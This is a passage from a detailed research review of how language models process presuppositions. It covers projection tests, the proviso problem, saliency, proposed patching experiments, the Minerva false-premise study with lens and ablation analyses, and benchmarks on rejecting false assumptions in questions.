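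Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave two of their smaller models up to three preceding sentences, which should help if the hidden states distinguish new information from given information. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, a less encouraging result for using probes to recover the structure of a conversation. The labels may be too noisy to reveal a small benefit, since two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8% of the three-way labels.

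## Presuppositions under negation, conditionals and belief verbs

"Theo's wife does not hate sonnets" implies that Theo has a wife, but not that she hates sonnets. A model that separates presupposed from asserted content should draw the first inference and not the second. The same is true for "Does Theo's wife hate sonnets?" and "Theo's wife might hate sonnets." Researchers can therefore use projection to test models on presuppositions that a probe cannot label because no separate clause states them.

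Researchers usually run this test as natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. A fair test needs hypotheses about both the presupposition and the asserted content. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise will correctly infer that Theo has a wife, so the test detects this shortcut only if it also includes "Theo's wife hates sonnets", which the model will mislabel.

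Early studies found roughly this weakness. On Parrish and colleagues' corpus, DeBERTa matched human judgments on 88.6% of negated sentences whose presupposition survived, but on only 32.1% of those where negation removed it. Half of the 12,000 pairs in *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) test asserted content. DeBERTa did well on these under negation, but it mostly treated "The boy might cut the tree again" as implying that he did cut it again.

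### The proviso problem

Conditionals are harder, because linguists disagree about what they presuppose. In "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the trigger "his wife" is in the second half. Heim's approach, which explained negation above, has a rule for conditionals too. The hearer temporarily adds the first half, A, to the common ground C and evaluates the second half, B, against the result:

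C + (if A, B) = C − ((C + A) − ((C + A) + B)).

In other words, the hearer removes the worlds in which A is true and B is false. The step (C + A) + B has a result only if B's presuppositions hold in every world of C + A, which contains only worlds where Theo hates sonnets. They need not hold in the other worlds, so the rule predicts the conditional presupposition that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife.

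Suppose a hearer doesn't know whether Theo hates sonnets. The hearer thinks Theo is married if he hates them, but could be married or single if he doesn't. This common ground satisfies the rule, so the sentence should leave open the possibility that he is single. But people who hear the sentence conclude that Theo has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

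One proposal is that hearers accommodate whichever presupposition is more plausible. Hating sonnets has nothing to do with being married, so it would be strange to assume that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But in "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", it makes sense to assume that John owns a wetsuit if he is a scuba diver, and a hearer may leave open whether he owns one.

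The Theo sentence is awkward for testing models because a model could give the human answer by following a very crude rule, that "his X" always implies "he has an X".

### Nine hundred pairs with the same label

In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of the proviso problem on language models, using 900 premise-hypothesis pairs from their own data set, *Let's CONFER* (2025). Each premise is a conditional with "again" or a possessive in its second half, and each hypothesis states the presupposition unconditionally. In half of the pairs, the first clause makes the presupposition more plausible, as in "If Randolf is a carpenter, he'll use his beading tools for designing." In the other half, the first clause is irrelevant to the presupposition, as in "If Lisa finishes the meeting early, she'll never drive a sports car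 again."

For all 900 pairs, the human label is "entailment" and the label based on linguistic theory is "neutral."

Azin and colleagues tested four small models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had been trained on general inference data, while Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with a billion parameters each, received instructions in a prompt. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored 100% against the human labels, and therefore 0% against the theoretical ones. Llama scored 74–86% against the human labels, depending on sentence type, and Gemma did worse.

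The perfect scores mean very little, because a program that always answers "entailment" would also get 100%. The lower scores are hard to interpret too, because the prompt told Llama and Gemma to choose entailment only if the hypothesis "must always be true", and a strict reader could reasonably answer "neutral".

Variants of the original sentences brought the total to about 8,500 pairs. Some added a second condition to the "if" clause, some rephrased the conditional as "either ... or", and some used a belief verb, as in "Sarah believes her friend is upstairs." After further training on CONFER, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored 99–100% on these variants. But the correct answer was still "entailment", so the program that ignores its input would have done just as well. The belief sentences could have been a better test, since they imply that Sarah has a friend but not that the friend is upstairs.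 Azin and colleagues tested only whether models infer that she has a friend, not whether they wrongly infer that the friend is upstairs.

Another set of variants changed the trigger phrase so that the inference no longer held, making "neutral" the correct label. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" does not imply that Matt has a wetsuit. Before the extra training, models recognised only 24–52% of such cases. After it, all four models scored below 4% on the sentences with "again". They would infer that Nadia has watched *Star Wars* from a premise saying that she will never watch *Titanic* again. On possessives, Llama scored above 80% and DeBERTa 0% when the first clause was irrelevant, but when it was relevant the best score was RoBERTa's 22%.

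A last set of variants changed how closely the two halves of the conditional were related but left the presupposition intact. In one "again" sentence about *Star Wars*, for example, the first clause mentioned either a conference or a film festival. Before the extra training, every model except Gemma scored above 80% on the "again" sentences in this set. Afterwards, Llama scored 47% and the other three scored below 15%, because they now answered "neutral". The models had therefore not simply learned to answer "entailment" every time. Azin and colleagues trace the drop to the CONFER training data, in which some sentences that combine "again" with a related first clause are labelled "neutral". The models had apparently learned to answer "neutral" whenever they saw that combination.

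These errors support the conclusion that the four models relied on surface patterns. They are weak evidence about current models, which are far larger.

### Saliency and attention

Azin and colleagues also examined which words influenced the answers, using a saliency method called integrated gradients. It starts from an uninformative baseline input x′, moves gradually to the real input x, and adds up how strongly the model's output F responds to input i along the way:

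IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The ratio is the trigger words' score divided by the average score over all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means average influence. On the structural variants, the ratio was between 11 and 17 for RoBERTa and below 1 for DeBERTa, although the two models were almost equally accurate. So RoBERTa's answers depended heavily on phrases like "his wife", while DeBERTa reached the same answers mostly from other words. The ratios did not change significantly when the trigger phrase no longer supported the hypothesis. This fits the idea that the models respond more to a trigger's position than to its meaning, although a non-significant change doesn't prove that there was no change.

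Saliency can't show what a model computes from the influential words. Consider two toy models with two inputs, one for "his" and one for "wife". The first computes x₁ × x₂ and the second computes 1.5x₁ + x₂. For the input (2, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), both output 6, and integrated gradients gives each word a score of 3 in both models. The scores match even though the first model needs both words together and the second adds separate evidence from each. Similarly, a high score for "his wife" is compatible with a model that marks the wife's existence as taken for granted and with one that has learned to turn "his wife" into "has a wife".

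The attention analysis has a similar limit. Attention weights measure how much a token draws on the hidden states of other tokens, but not whether the information it draws includes a presupposition's status. In the "again" sentences where accuracy collapsed, the noun phrase in the hypothesis (such as "Star Wars") attended less to the context phrase (such as "attends a movie festival") than in the original sentences. The context phrase also attended more to the special tokens that mark boundaries in the text, although for RoBERTa this change was not significant at the 5% level. These shifts accompanied the errors, but nobody altered the attention weights to see whether the answers would change.

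### Ratings from people and larger models

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, compared models with people. They wrote 90 conditionals, three for each of 30 presuppositions such as "has a guitar". The three differed in how much the first clause raised the probability of the presupposition. 120 participants and four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) rated how likely the presupposition was on a scale from 0 to 7. Some participants also read a line of background, such as where the person described came from.

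According to the account that motivated the experiment, a relevant first clause encourages the conditional reading and an irrelevant one encourages the unconditional reading, which suggests that ratings for p should be higher when the first clause is irrelevant. People instead gave clearly lower ratings in the irrelevant cases, perhaps because they found sentences like "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" too odd to trust. Without background information, Llama's average rating also fell, from 5.60 for relevant clauses to 5.17 for irrelevant ones, and Qwen's fell from 6.37 to 6.03. GPT-5's rose from 5.83 to 6.53 and Gemini's from 6.60 to 6.93, so the two larger models fit the account better than people did.

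Qwen's ratings were closest to the human ranking of the sentences, with a correlation of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. GPT-5's ratings showed no significant correlation. But when background was present, GPT-5's written explanations met 63% of the criteria on a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, against 39% for Qwen's. Another language model graded the explanations, and it agreed with two linguistics students on 79% of the judgements the students checked. Azin, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may reward models for explaining themselves well. The explanations are also model outputs, like the ratings, and may not describe the computation that produced the ratings.

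The ratings also depend on how plausible the statement is on its own. Most people own a smartphone, so a model may rate "Alex has a smartphone" as likely whether or not the sentence presupposes it. Subtracting each model's rating of the same statement without the conditional would better measure what the sentence contributed.

### Do the unicorns exist?

*There is No Spoon* (Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, 2026) tested whether models still infer what a sentence presupposes, but not what it asserts, when the sentence is turned into a conditional, a question or a statement with "might". The main experiment used 16,000 pairs, each with a premise such as "All unicorns hit the ball" and a hypothesis such as "There was at least one unicorn." The premises used ten determiners, including "every", "the", "some" and "no", and appeared as plain statements and in the three other forms. A pretest with 1,600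 pairs checked whether the models also inferred asserted content, for example from "The unicorns might hit the ball" that the unicorns hit it.

| | Statement | Conditional | "Might" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence inferred: DeBERTa | 86.6% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Existence inferred: Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% | 81.4% | 85.5% | 58.8% |
| Existence inferred: Gemma 3 12B | 91.7% | 87.9% | 87.8% | 94.6% |
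| Asserted content correct: DeBERTa | 100% | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Asserted content correct: Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Asserted content correct: Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 32.5% | 8.5% | 0% |

Gemma appears best at projection in the upper half of the table, where it inferred existence from 94.6% of questions, but these inferences are no evidence that it separates presupposed from asserted content. The lower half shows that it never chose "neutral", the correct label for asserted content in a question. It treated "Did the unicorns hit the ball?" as settling whether they did. DeBERTa, which had been trained on inference data, did separate the two kinds of content in questions and after "might".

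Training on inference helped the newer models too. After this training, Llama handled asserted content correctly in all conditionals, 95.0% of sentences with "might" and 62.4% of questions. The training data contained no examples of this kind of presupposition, and Wörgötter and colleagues conclude that the training stabilised a sensitivity the models already had. The models may also have learned the task while still treating anything a sentence mentions as existing by default.

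The results for "no" look more like word matching. The trained models labelled "There was at least one student" a contradiction of sentences like "No students hit the ball" more than 85% of the time. Wörgötter and colleagues expected this, because they take "no students" to presuppose that there are no students. On the standard logical meaning, though, "No students hit the ball" can be true when there are students and they all missed the ball.

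In a second experiment, a line of context before the premise said that unicorns were fictional. This cut the trained Llama's probability for "entailment" to between 0.10 and 0.23. People cancel presuppositions in similar circumstances, but the model may have compared the hypothesis with the context line and ignored the premise. Removing the premise would test this. The experiments also had no human comparison group. They left out ordinary negation because sentences like "All unicorns did not hit the ball" are ambiguous.

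### Patching between "knows" and "thinks"

None of these results shows that a model represents presupposed content as presupposed, since it can draw the correct inference by matching trigger words. Intervening on hidden states could provide stronger evidence. Factive verbs such as "know" and "realise", which normally presuppose the clause that follows, are well suited to this. "Theo knows that the shop is closed" takes the closure for granted, while "Theo thinks that the shop is closed" does not. Both sentences contain the words "the shop is closed", so an experimenter can compare the hidden states token by token, which was impossible for "stopped stealing laptops".

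But verbs are only a rough guide to what a speaker accepts. In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT to predict how factual an event is on a scale from −3 to 3. When a speaker "was convinced" of something but added "it appears I was mistaken", people rated it −2 on average, while BERT predicted 0.98, in line with other sentences containing "convinced". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open models, reports that "thinks" biases both people and language models towards attributing a mistaken belief in false-belief stories, so it is not a neutral baseline either.

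The obvious experiment is to run both Theo sentences, each followed by "Is the shop closed?", and copy a hidden state from the "knows" run into the "thinks" run. If the answer moves towards "yes", that state carries information about whether to accept the clause. Patching the verb itself in an early layer does little more than replace the word, a problem that *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes for patches at the tokens where two prompts differ. Patching the later word "closed" would be more informative, because its hidden state can reflect the verb before it.

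But this patch alone would test whether the model represents the closure as true, not whether it represents it as asserted or presupposed, because "knows" also implies that the shop is closed. A better comparison is between "Theo knows that the shop is closed" and "The shop is closed, and Theo knows it." Both imply the closure, but only the second asserts it. If a patch made the model more likely to continue a denial with "No, it isn't" and less likely to continue with "No, he doesn't", while the model still answered that the shop was closed, the patched state would carry some information about whether the closure is asserted or presupposed. The two sentences differ in grammar and word order, so the same patch would also need to work with other presupposition triggers.

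Nobody appears to have published either experiment as of December 2026. In related work on belief, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) covers 18 verbs and includes an intervention on attention, but it studies whether models acknowledge a belief the user has stated. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies separate attention heads in the Pythia models for reporting a character's belief and for reporting world knowledge, and confirms their roles by ablation.

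The closest causal experiment is in Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Their models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Building on earlier interventions in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), they searched for a small set of directions in the hidden state that controls the answer when its values are copied from another run. The directions that controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief also controlled it in answers about reality, with 89–95% of the effect. These directions therefore stored a colour without marking it as believed or real. Other directions, at the point where the model answers, determined which of the two colours it reported. The pattern held in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

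Those sentences state the truth separately, so the experiment doesn't directly test presupposition. Steele and colleagues use "knows" in some test items, but only to tell the model the cup's true colour, not as a contrast with "thinks". Their result suggests that the proposed patch could be misleading. If models treat factive clauses similarly, the hidden state at "closed" may store the content without marking whether Theo knows it or merely thinks it, and the verb may matter only when the model reads a question. Patching "closed" would then change nothing, even in a model that makes the distinction, so the proposed experiment should also patch the last token of the question.

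## The same falsehood asserted and presupposed

One published study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), compares asserted and presupposed versions of the same content and intervenes on hidden states. It tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian chatbot with 7 billion parameters that the university research group Sapienza NLP released in November 2024 (European Open Source AI Index, *Minerva*). The model went along with far more falsehoods when the prompt presupposed them than when it asserted them. However, most of the presupposed prompts also asked about a different subject, so the gap may not be due to presupposition.

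### Twenty-five facts in five wordings

Davide and Collovà took 25 facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and contradicted each one in five wordings, for 125 prompts in total. The article prints only the presupposed wording for each fact, in Italian. The first example in the table is a translation of one of these prompts. The other four are invented to illustrate Davide and Collovà's names for the wordings.

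| Wording | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed falsehood | How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have? | 18 of 25 |
| Fabricated source | According to a 2019 atlas, London is the capital of France. What is the capital of France? | 3 of 25 |
| Appeal to consensus | Everyone agrees that London is the capital of France. What is the capital of France? | 4 of 25 |
| False premise | London is the capital of France. What is the capital of France? | 3 of 25 |
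| Leading question | The capital of France is London, isn't it? | 1 of 25 |

Minerva also answered 20 control prompts with true premises, and got all of them right.

Because the same facts appear in every row, Davide and Collovà used Cochran's Q, a test for whether several success rates differ when they come from the same items. Let k be the number of wordings, C the number of errors for each wording, R the number of errors for each fact, and N the total number of errors. Then

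Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − N²) / (k N − ΣR²).

Here k is 5 and N is 18 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 29. The squares of the five error counts add up to 359. Seventeen facts produced one error each, one produced two, two produced three each and one produced four, so ΣR² is 55. This gives Q = 4 × (1,795 − 841) / (145 − 55) = 42.4. If the wording made no difference, Q would exceed 9.5 only about 5% of the time, so the differences between wordings are very unlikely to be due to chance.

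The pairwise comparisons are just as lopsided. For example, the model got 18 facts wrong with the presupposed wording but not with the leading question, and the reverse happened for one fact.

### What the questions ask for

Davide and Collovà describe the prompts in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that the presupposed version "asks about something else" while the others ask for the truth. In the body, they write that every wording ends by asking for the correct name, and that only the way of asserting the falsehood changes while "the question and the request to correct are identical".

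The printed prompts mostly support the abstract. Of the 25 questions that presuppose the falsehood, 19 ask about something other than the disputed fact, such as the population of London or the year in which Einstein published the theory of evolution. The other six ask for the fact itself, as in "Who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony?" and "In which city is the Leaning Tower of Venice?" So for most facts, the presupposed wording differs from the others in what it asks as well as in how it conveys the falsehood.

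The six exceptions allow a rough check. The appendices list errors by fact and ablation outcomes by prompt, so matching the two lists shows which presupposed questions the model got wrong.

| Facts | Wrong when presupposed | Wrong in the other four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 whose presupposed question asks for the disputed fact | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| 19 whose presupposed question asks about something else | 14 of 19 (74%) | 6 of 76 (8%) |

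Minerva did about as badly on the six questions that ask for the fact as on the rest. If the change of subject explained everything, it should have done much better on those six. This is some evidence that presupposing the falsehood has an effect of its own, but it comes from only six facts, and one of them is evidence against it. Minerva named the right painter when asked "Who painted Caravaggio's Mona Lisa?" but got three of the other four Mona Lisa prompts wrong.

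The scoring creates a further problem for the other 19 questions. Davide and Collovà counted an answer as correct only if it stated the true name. The reply "London has about nine million inhabitants" is true and answers the question, but it counts as an error because it does not mention Paris. It lets a false presupposition pass without asserting that London is the capital of France, and Stalnaker's distinction between accepting a proposition and believing it applies here too. In the other wordings, the question asks for the capital, so a wrong answer has to assert the falsehood. The 18 errors in this wording and the one to four errors in the others are therefore partly different kinds of mistake.

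One of the falsehoods isn't clearly false, either. An answer to "How many litres of blood does the liver filter each day?" counts as an error unless it mentions the kidneys, although the liver also filters blood. Minerva failed on this fact in four of the five wordings, more than on any other fact.

Seven of the 25 presupposed questions put the falsehood in an appositive, like "capital of France" in the London example. An appositive is not a presupposition in the strict sense, so these questions test backgrounding in general.

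A prompt that asserts the falsehood and then changes the subject would help separate the two explanations. For instance, "London is the capital of France. How many people live there?" could be compared with "Few visitors know that London is the capital of France. How many people live there?" Both end with the same question, but only the second presupposes the falsehood. If Minerva corrected the falsehood equally often in both, the change of subject would be enough to explain the original gap. Each prompt also needs a version that ends with "What is the capital of France?", to check that the model can correct the falsehood when asked about it directly.

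### The Jacobian lens

Wrong answers alone don't show whether Minerva had access to the right one. To look for it, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score that reflects how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to say that word. (Strictly, it scores tokens, so it works only for answers that are a single token.)

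A model normally scores words only at the last layer, by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed output vector u for each word. The lens extends this to earlier layers in three steps:

1. Measure how a small change to the hidden state at a given layer would change the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
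2. Average this matrix over many prompts and positions to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. For each word w, compute the direction v = Jᵀu, and score the word by the dot product v·h, where h is the hidden state.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same construction, with one direction per vocabulary token.

In a toy example, the hidden state is h = (2, 1), the direction for "London" is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for "Paris" is (1, −0.2). London scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and Paris scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so London ranks above Paris.

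Davide and Collovà call the truth "suppressed" when the model's answer is wrong but the right word ranks in the lens's top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29 of Minerva's 32. Minerva's vocabulary has 51,200 tokens, so a random word would rarely rank that high. By this definition, the truth was suppressed in 25 of the 29 errors, including all 18 errors on presupposed falsehoods. The count falls to 20 if the right word has to be in the top five and to five if it has to come first. Widening the cut-off to the top 25 adds no cases.

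"Suppressed" suggests that the model had worked out the right answer and held it back, but a top-ten rank can't show that. A question that mentions France and a capital may push "Paris" into the top ten whether or not the model has identified it as the correction. A useful control would be the rank of related but wrong words, such as "Lyon" or "Marseille". Davide and Collovà don't report one, and they give no false-positive rate for the lens. They do mention that a question about the Mona Lisa brings up the names of several competing painters at an early layer, as one would expect from loose association.

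The logit lens is a simpler alternative to the Jacobian lens. It skips the Jacobian and applies the output vectors directly to an earlier hidden state. This is equivalent to setting J to the identity matrix, and it assumes that each concept has the same direction at every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that this assumption makes the logit lens unreliable in early layers, and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. On Minerva's errors, the logit lens found the right word in 21 of 29 cases, compared with 25 for the Jacobian lens. All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but four cases are too few for statistical significance (p = 0.125).

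The advantage does not hold for every model. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, the logit lens recovered the model's next word better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is most informative in intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layers used for Minerva, from 61% to 94% of its depth, mostly fall within that range. Davide and Collovà fitted their lens on 100 text sequences, a tenth as many as in the original work, so its readings are probably noisier.

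### Removing the false word

Davide and Collovà tested whether the false word was blocking the true one by removing the false word's direction from the hidden states and having the model answer again. They did this for the 25 suppressed cases, at every position and in layers 19 to 29. As controls, they removed a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word, and the direction of the true word.

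| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The last row shows that disturbing the model's answers isn't enough to correct them. The intervention corrected 11 answers, partially improved five, left six unchanged, and made three worse because the model stopped giving an informative answer.

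Two people judged the results for the false word and the random direction, without knowing which was which. For the false word, they agreed in 84% of cases on whether the answer was corrected. One counted 13 corrections and the other 11, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using all five labels, they agreed in 68% of cases (kappa 0.54), so the distinction between a partial correction and an unchanged answer is less reliable than the main count. For the unrelated word and the true word, Davide and Collovà used an automatic check, which found no corrections even though it tends to overcount them.

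If removing the false word and removing a random direction were equally likely to produce a correction, the chance of an 11–0 split either way would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. This treats the 11 corrections as independent, but they cover only eight different facts, and four of the corrections concern the liver and the kidneys. Counting each fact once gives 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, which is still strong evidence that the choice of direction matters.

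The corrections are harder to interpret. In the toy example, removing the London direction turns the hidden state (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). London's score falls from 2.0 to 0 and Paris's from 1.8 to 0.92, so Paris now ranks first even though its score has dropped. Something similar may have happened in Minerva. With "London" unavailable, the model may have named the next candidate, which for a question about France's capital is likely to be Paris.

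Another check by Davide and Collovà fits this reading. They removed the true word's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and only 17 of the answers were still correct. The sentences stayed fluent but lost the name, as in "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". Removing a word's direction mainly stops the model from saying that word. The experiment doesn't identify the components, such as attention heads, that carry the false word into the answer.

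It also provides no evidence that the model marks the falsehood as presupposed. The intervention corrected 8 of the 18 presupposed cases (44%) and 3 of the 7 others (43%). The second figure is weak evidence, since all three corrections are about the kidneys. Still, the intervention targets the identity of a word, "London", so it should work the same way however the prompt introduces that word.

The Jacobian was unnecessary for this step. By the automatic count, removing the logit lens's direction restored the right word in 12 of the 25 cases, and removing the Jacobian lens's direction restored it in 13. Fitting the Jacobian lens took hours on a graphics processor, so a researcher who only wants to intervene could use the logit lens and save that time.

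### A probe that reads falsehood but changes nothing

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to tell prompts with false premises from prompts with true ones. They used 640 prompts about 64 other facts, in the same five wordings. Each false prompt had a true counterpart that differed only in the name, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the wording. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On facts it had not seen, the probe was right 77% of the time at layer 10, about a third of the way through the model, but its accuracy fell to about 61% in layers 19 to 29.

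Davide and Collovà then removed the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29 for the 25 suppressed cases. Three answers changed, but none became correct. They conclude that a property can be decoded from a model's hidden states without controlling what the model says.

That conclusion is true in general, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. If the direction carries a signal that the premise is false, and the model's corrections depend on that signal, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods. Removing it would not lead the model to correct the 25 falsehoods it had already accepted, so the experiment would produce zero corrections whether or not the model uses the direction. A better test would remove the direction on the 96 prompts where Minerva resisted the falsehood and check whether it began to accept it. Another would strengthen the direction in the 25 failed cases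 and check whether Minerva began to correct the user.

The intervention may also have started too late. The probe worked best at layer 10, but the intervention began at layer 19. By then, the model may already have used the information and stored the result in another form.

The probe was also less useful than the lens for detecting that something was wrong. At its best layer, it flagged 18 of the model's 29 errors, but also 4 of the 20 controls with true premises. In the later layers, it flagged 14 errors and 5 controls.

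The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the premise is true, so even a perfect version of this probe would detect only truth. Davide and Collovà did not train a probe to distinguish asserted from presupposed content, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether Minerva internally distinguishes the two.

### Direct and loaded questions

Minerva is one model, and the other results of this kind come only from models' answers. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, compared what three models know about German politics with how they handle false presuppositions on the same topics. They started from the official positions of four parties on 38 policy claims. Direct questions asked whether a party held its real position (correct answer "yes") or the opposite one (correct answer "no"). Loaded questions presupposed the opposite position.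 For example, one asked whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a national currency, which it doesn't.

| | Direct question, answer "yes": correct | Direct question, answer "no": correct | Loaded question: false presupposition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% |

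The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both require the model to contradict something in the question. The first two columns show that GPT-4o and Mistral do better when the correct answer is to agree than when it is to disagree. This explains part of the apparent gap between answering direct questions correctly and rejecting false presuppositions, but missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the rest. Even when GPT-4o answered both direct questions about a position correctly all three times, it rejected the false presupposition in all three replies to a loaded question only 52.7% of the time.

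The loaded questions change the subject too. "Is it true that the party wants this?" is about the party's position, while "Did voters discover that the party wants this?" is about voters. The direct questions also don't assert the falsehood, since asking whether a claim is true doesn't commit the speaker to it. The study therefore shows that models often fail to apply what they know to a loaded question, but it doesn't isolate presupposition any better than the Minerva study does.

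A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), varied the trigger. Each prompt used one of 23 triggers, of seven types, to falsely presuppose that a politician had been active at another party's conference. Combining the triggers with two levels of plausibility, three types of sentence and eight pairings of parties gave 1,104 prompts. GPT-4o rejected the presupposition in 84.1% of its replies, Llama in 15.6% and Mistral in 2.4%.

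Rejection rates varied with the type of trigger, but not in the same way for both models. GPT-4o rejected false presuppositions least often when the trigger was a possessive (73.6%) and most often when it was a change-of-state verb such as "stop" (89.9%). Llama rejected them most often with possessives, but still only 21.5% of the time. When Sieker and colleagues accounted for the other factors, trigger type had no significant overall effect on rejection by either model.

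Plausibility mattered much more. GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, and 73.7% of those about ordinary ones, such as giving a speech. This may also help explain why its rejection rate was more than twice as high here as in the study of party positions. A politician appearing at a rival party's conference is plainly odd, while recognising a misstated policy position takes specific knowledge. If models reject presuppositions mainly because the content looks implausible, they could do so without representing the content as presupposed. Since none of the 1,104 prompts asserted the same falsehoods, the study can't show whether models would have rejected them more often as assertions.

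More recent models still have the problem. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims to models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at five strengths of presupposition ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. When the models reasoned in writing before replying, they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. At the highest strength, the figure was 37–70%.

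The average includes the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so not all of these failures come from accepting a premise. What the user wants also changes along the scale. Demanding an article in support of a claim is different from asking whether the claim is true, and a model may comply with the demand without being misled by the presupposition. As with Minerva, the different wordings of a claim differ in more than whether they presuppose it.

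### How carefully people check what a question takes for granted

People make similar mistakes. Sieker and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Erickson and Mattson on what is now called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Like most of Minerva's presupposed prompts, the question contains a wrong name and asks about something else.

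A common explanation is that hearers process presupposed content less thoroughly because the speaker presents it as settled, which gives them little reason to examine it. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues review earlier evidence that people are more conscious of content when a sentence asserts it. In their own experiment, native speakers read tweets by Italian politicians and then answered questions about what the tweets conveyed. The readers recalled presupposed content more accurately when it was introduced by a change-of-state verb, such as "stop", than by a definite description, such as "the failure of the reform". Masia and colleagues suggest that change-of-state verbs make readers picture an earlier state of affairs, while definite descriptions let them skim.

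GPT-4o's results in the trigger study point in the same direction. It did better on change-of-state verbs than on possessives, which also work as definite descriptions. Llama did slightly better on possessives. The comparison is loose, because remembering what a tweet conveyed is not the same as noticing that it is false.

Some of the human evidence points away from shallow processing. In some experiments that Masia and colleagues review, people read a sentence more slowly when it contained a presupposition trigger, perhaps because they were searching their memory for the earlier information it referred to. In another, brain recordings showed a stronger response when later text contradicted a presupposed clause than when it contradicted a clause under a verb that presupposes nothing. So people do register presuppositions and build on them, but they may be less likely to ask whether those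 presuppositions are true.

Whether people notice a falsehood also depends on the task. Syrett and Koev's students had to judge whether whole sentences were true, and they nearly always rejected a sentence when only its side comment was false. The Moses question asks for a number instead, and people tend to miss the error. Most of Minerva's presupposed prompts differ from its asserted ones in the same way, so it would be useful to know how people answer both. According to Sieker and colleagues, no comprehensive study has examined how people reply to false presuppositions. Without one, it is hard to say whether 18 errors in 25 is worse than a person would do when asked for the population of "London, capital of France".

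## Detecting false assumptions in real questions from hidden states

Researchers wrote the falsehoods in the Minerva and German politics experiments. People who ask sincere questions make less obvious mistakes, and a method for catching false premises would have to work on those. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a probe on hidden states using questions from Reddit. The probe detected false premises better than the models' own answers and self-assessments did, but it still missed many.

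### Five models on CREPE

The questions come from CREPE, a data set built from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its annotators judged that about a quarter of the questions rest on a false presupposition. An invented example is "Why does the Moon only come out at night?" The Moon is often visible during the day, so explaining why it is absent then would reinforce the mistake.

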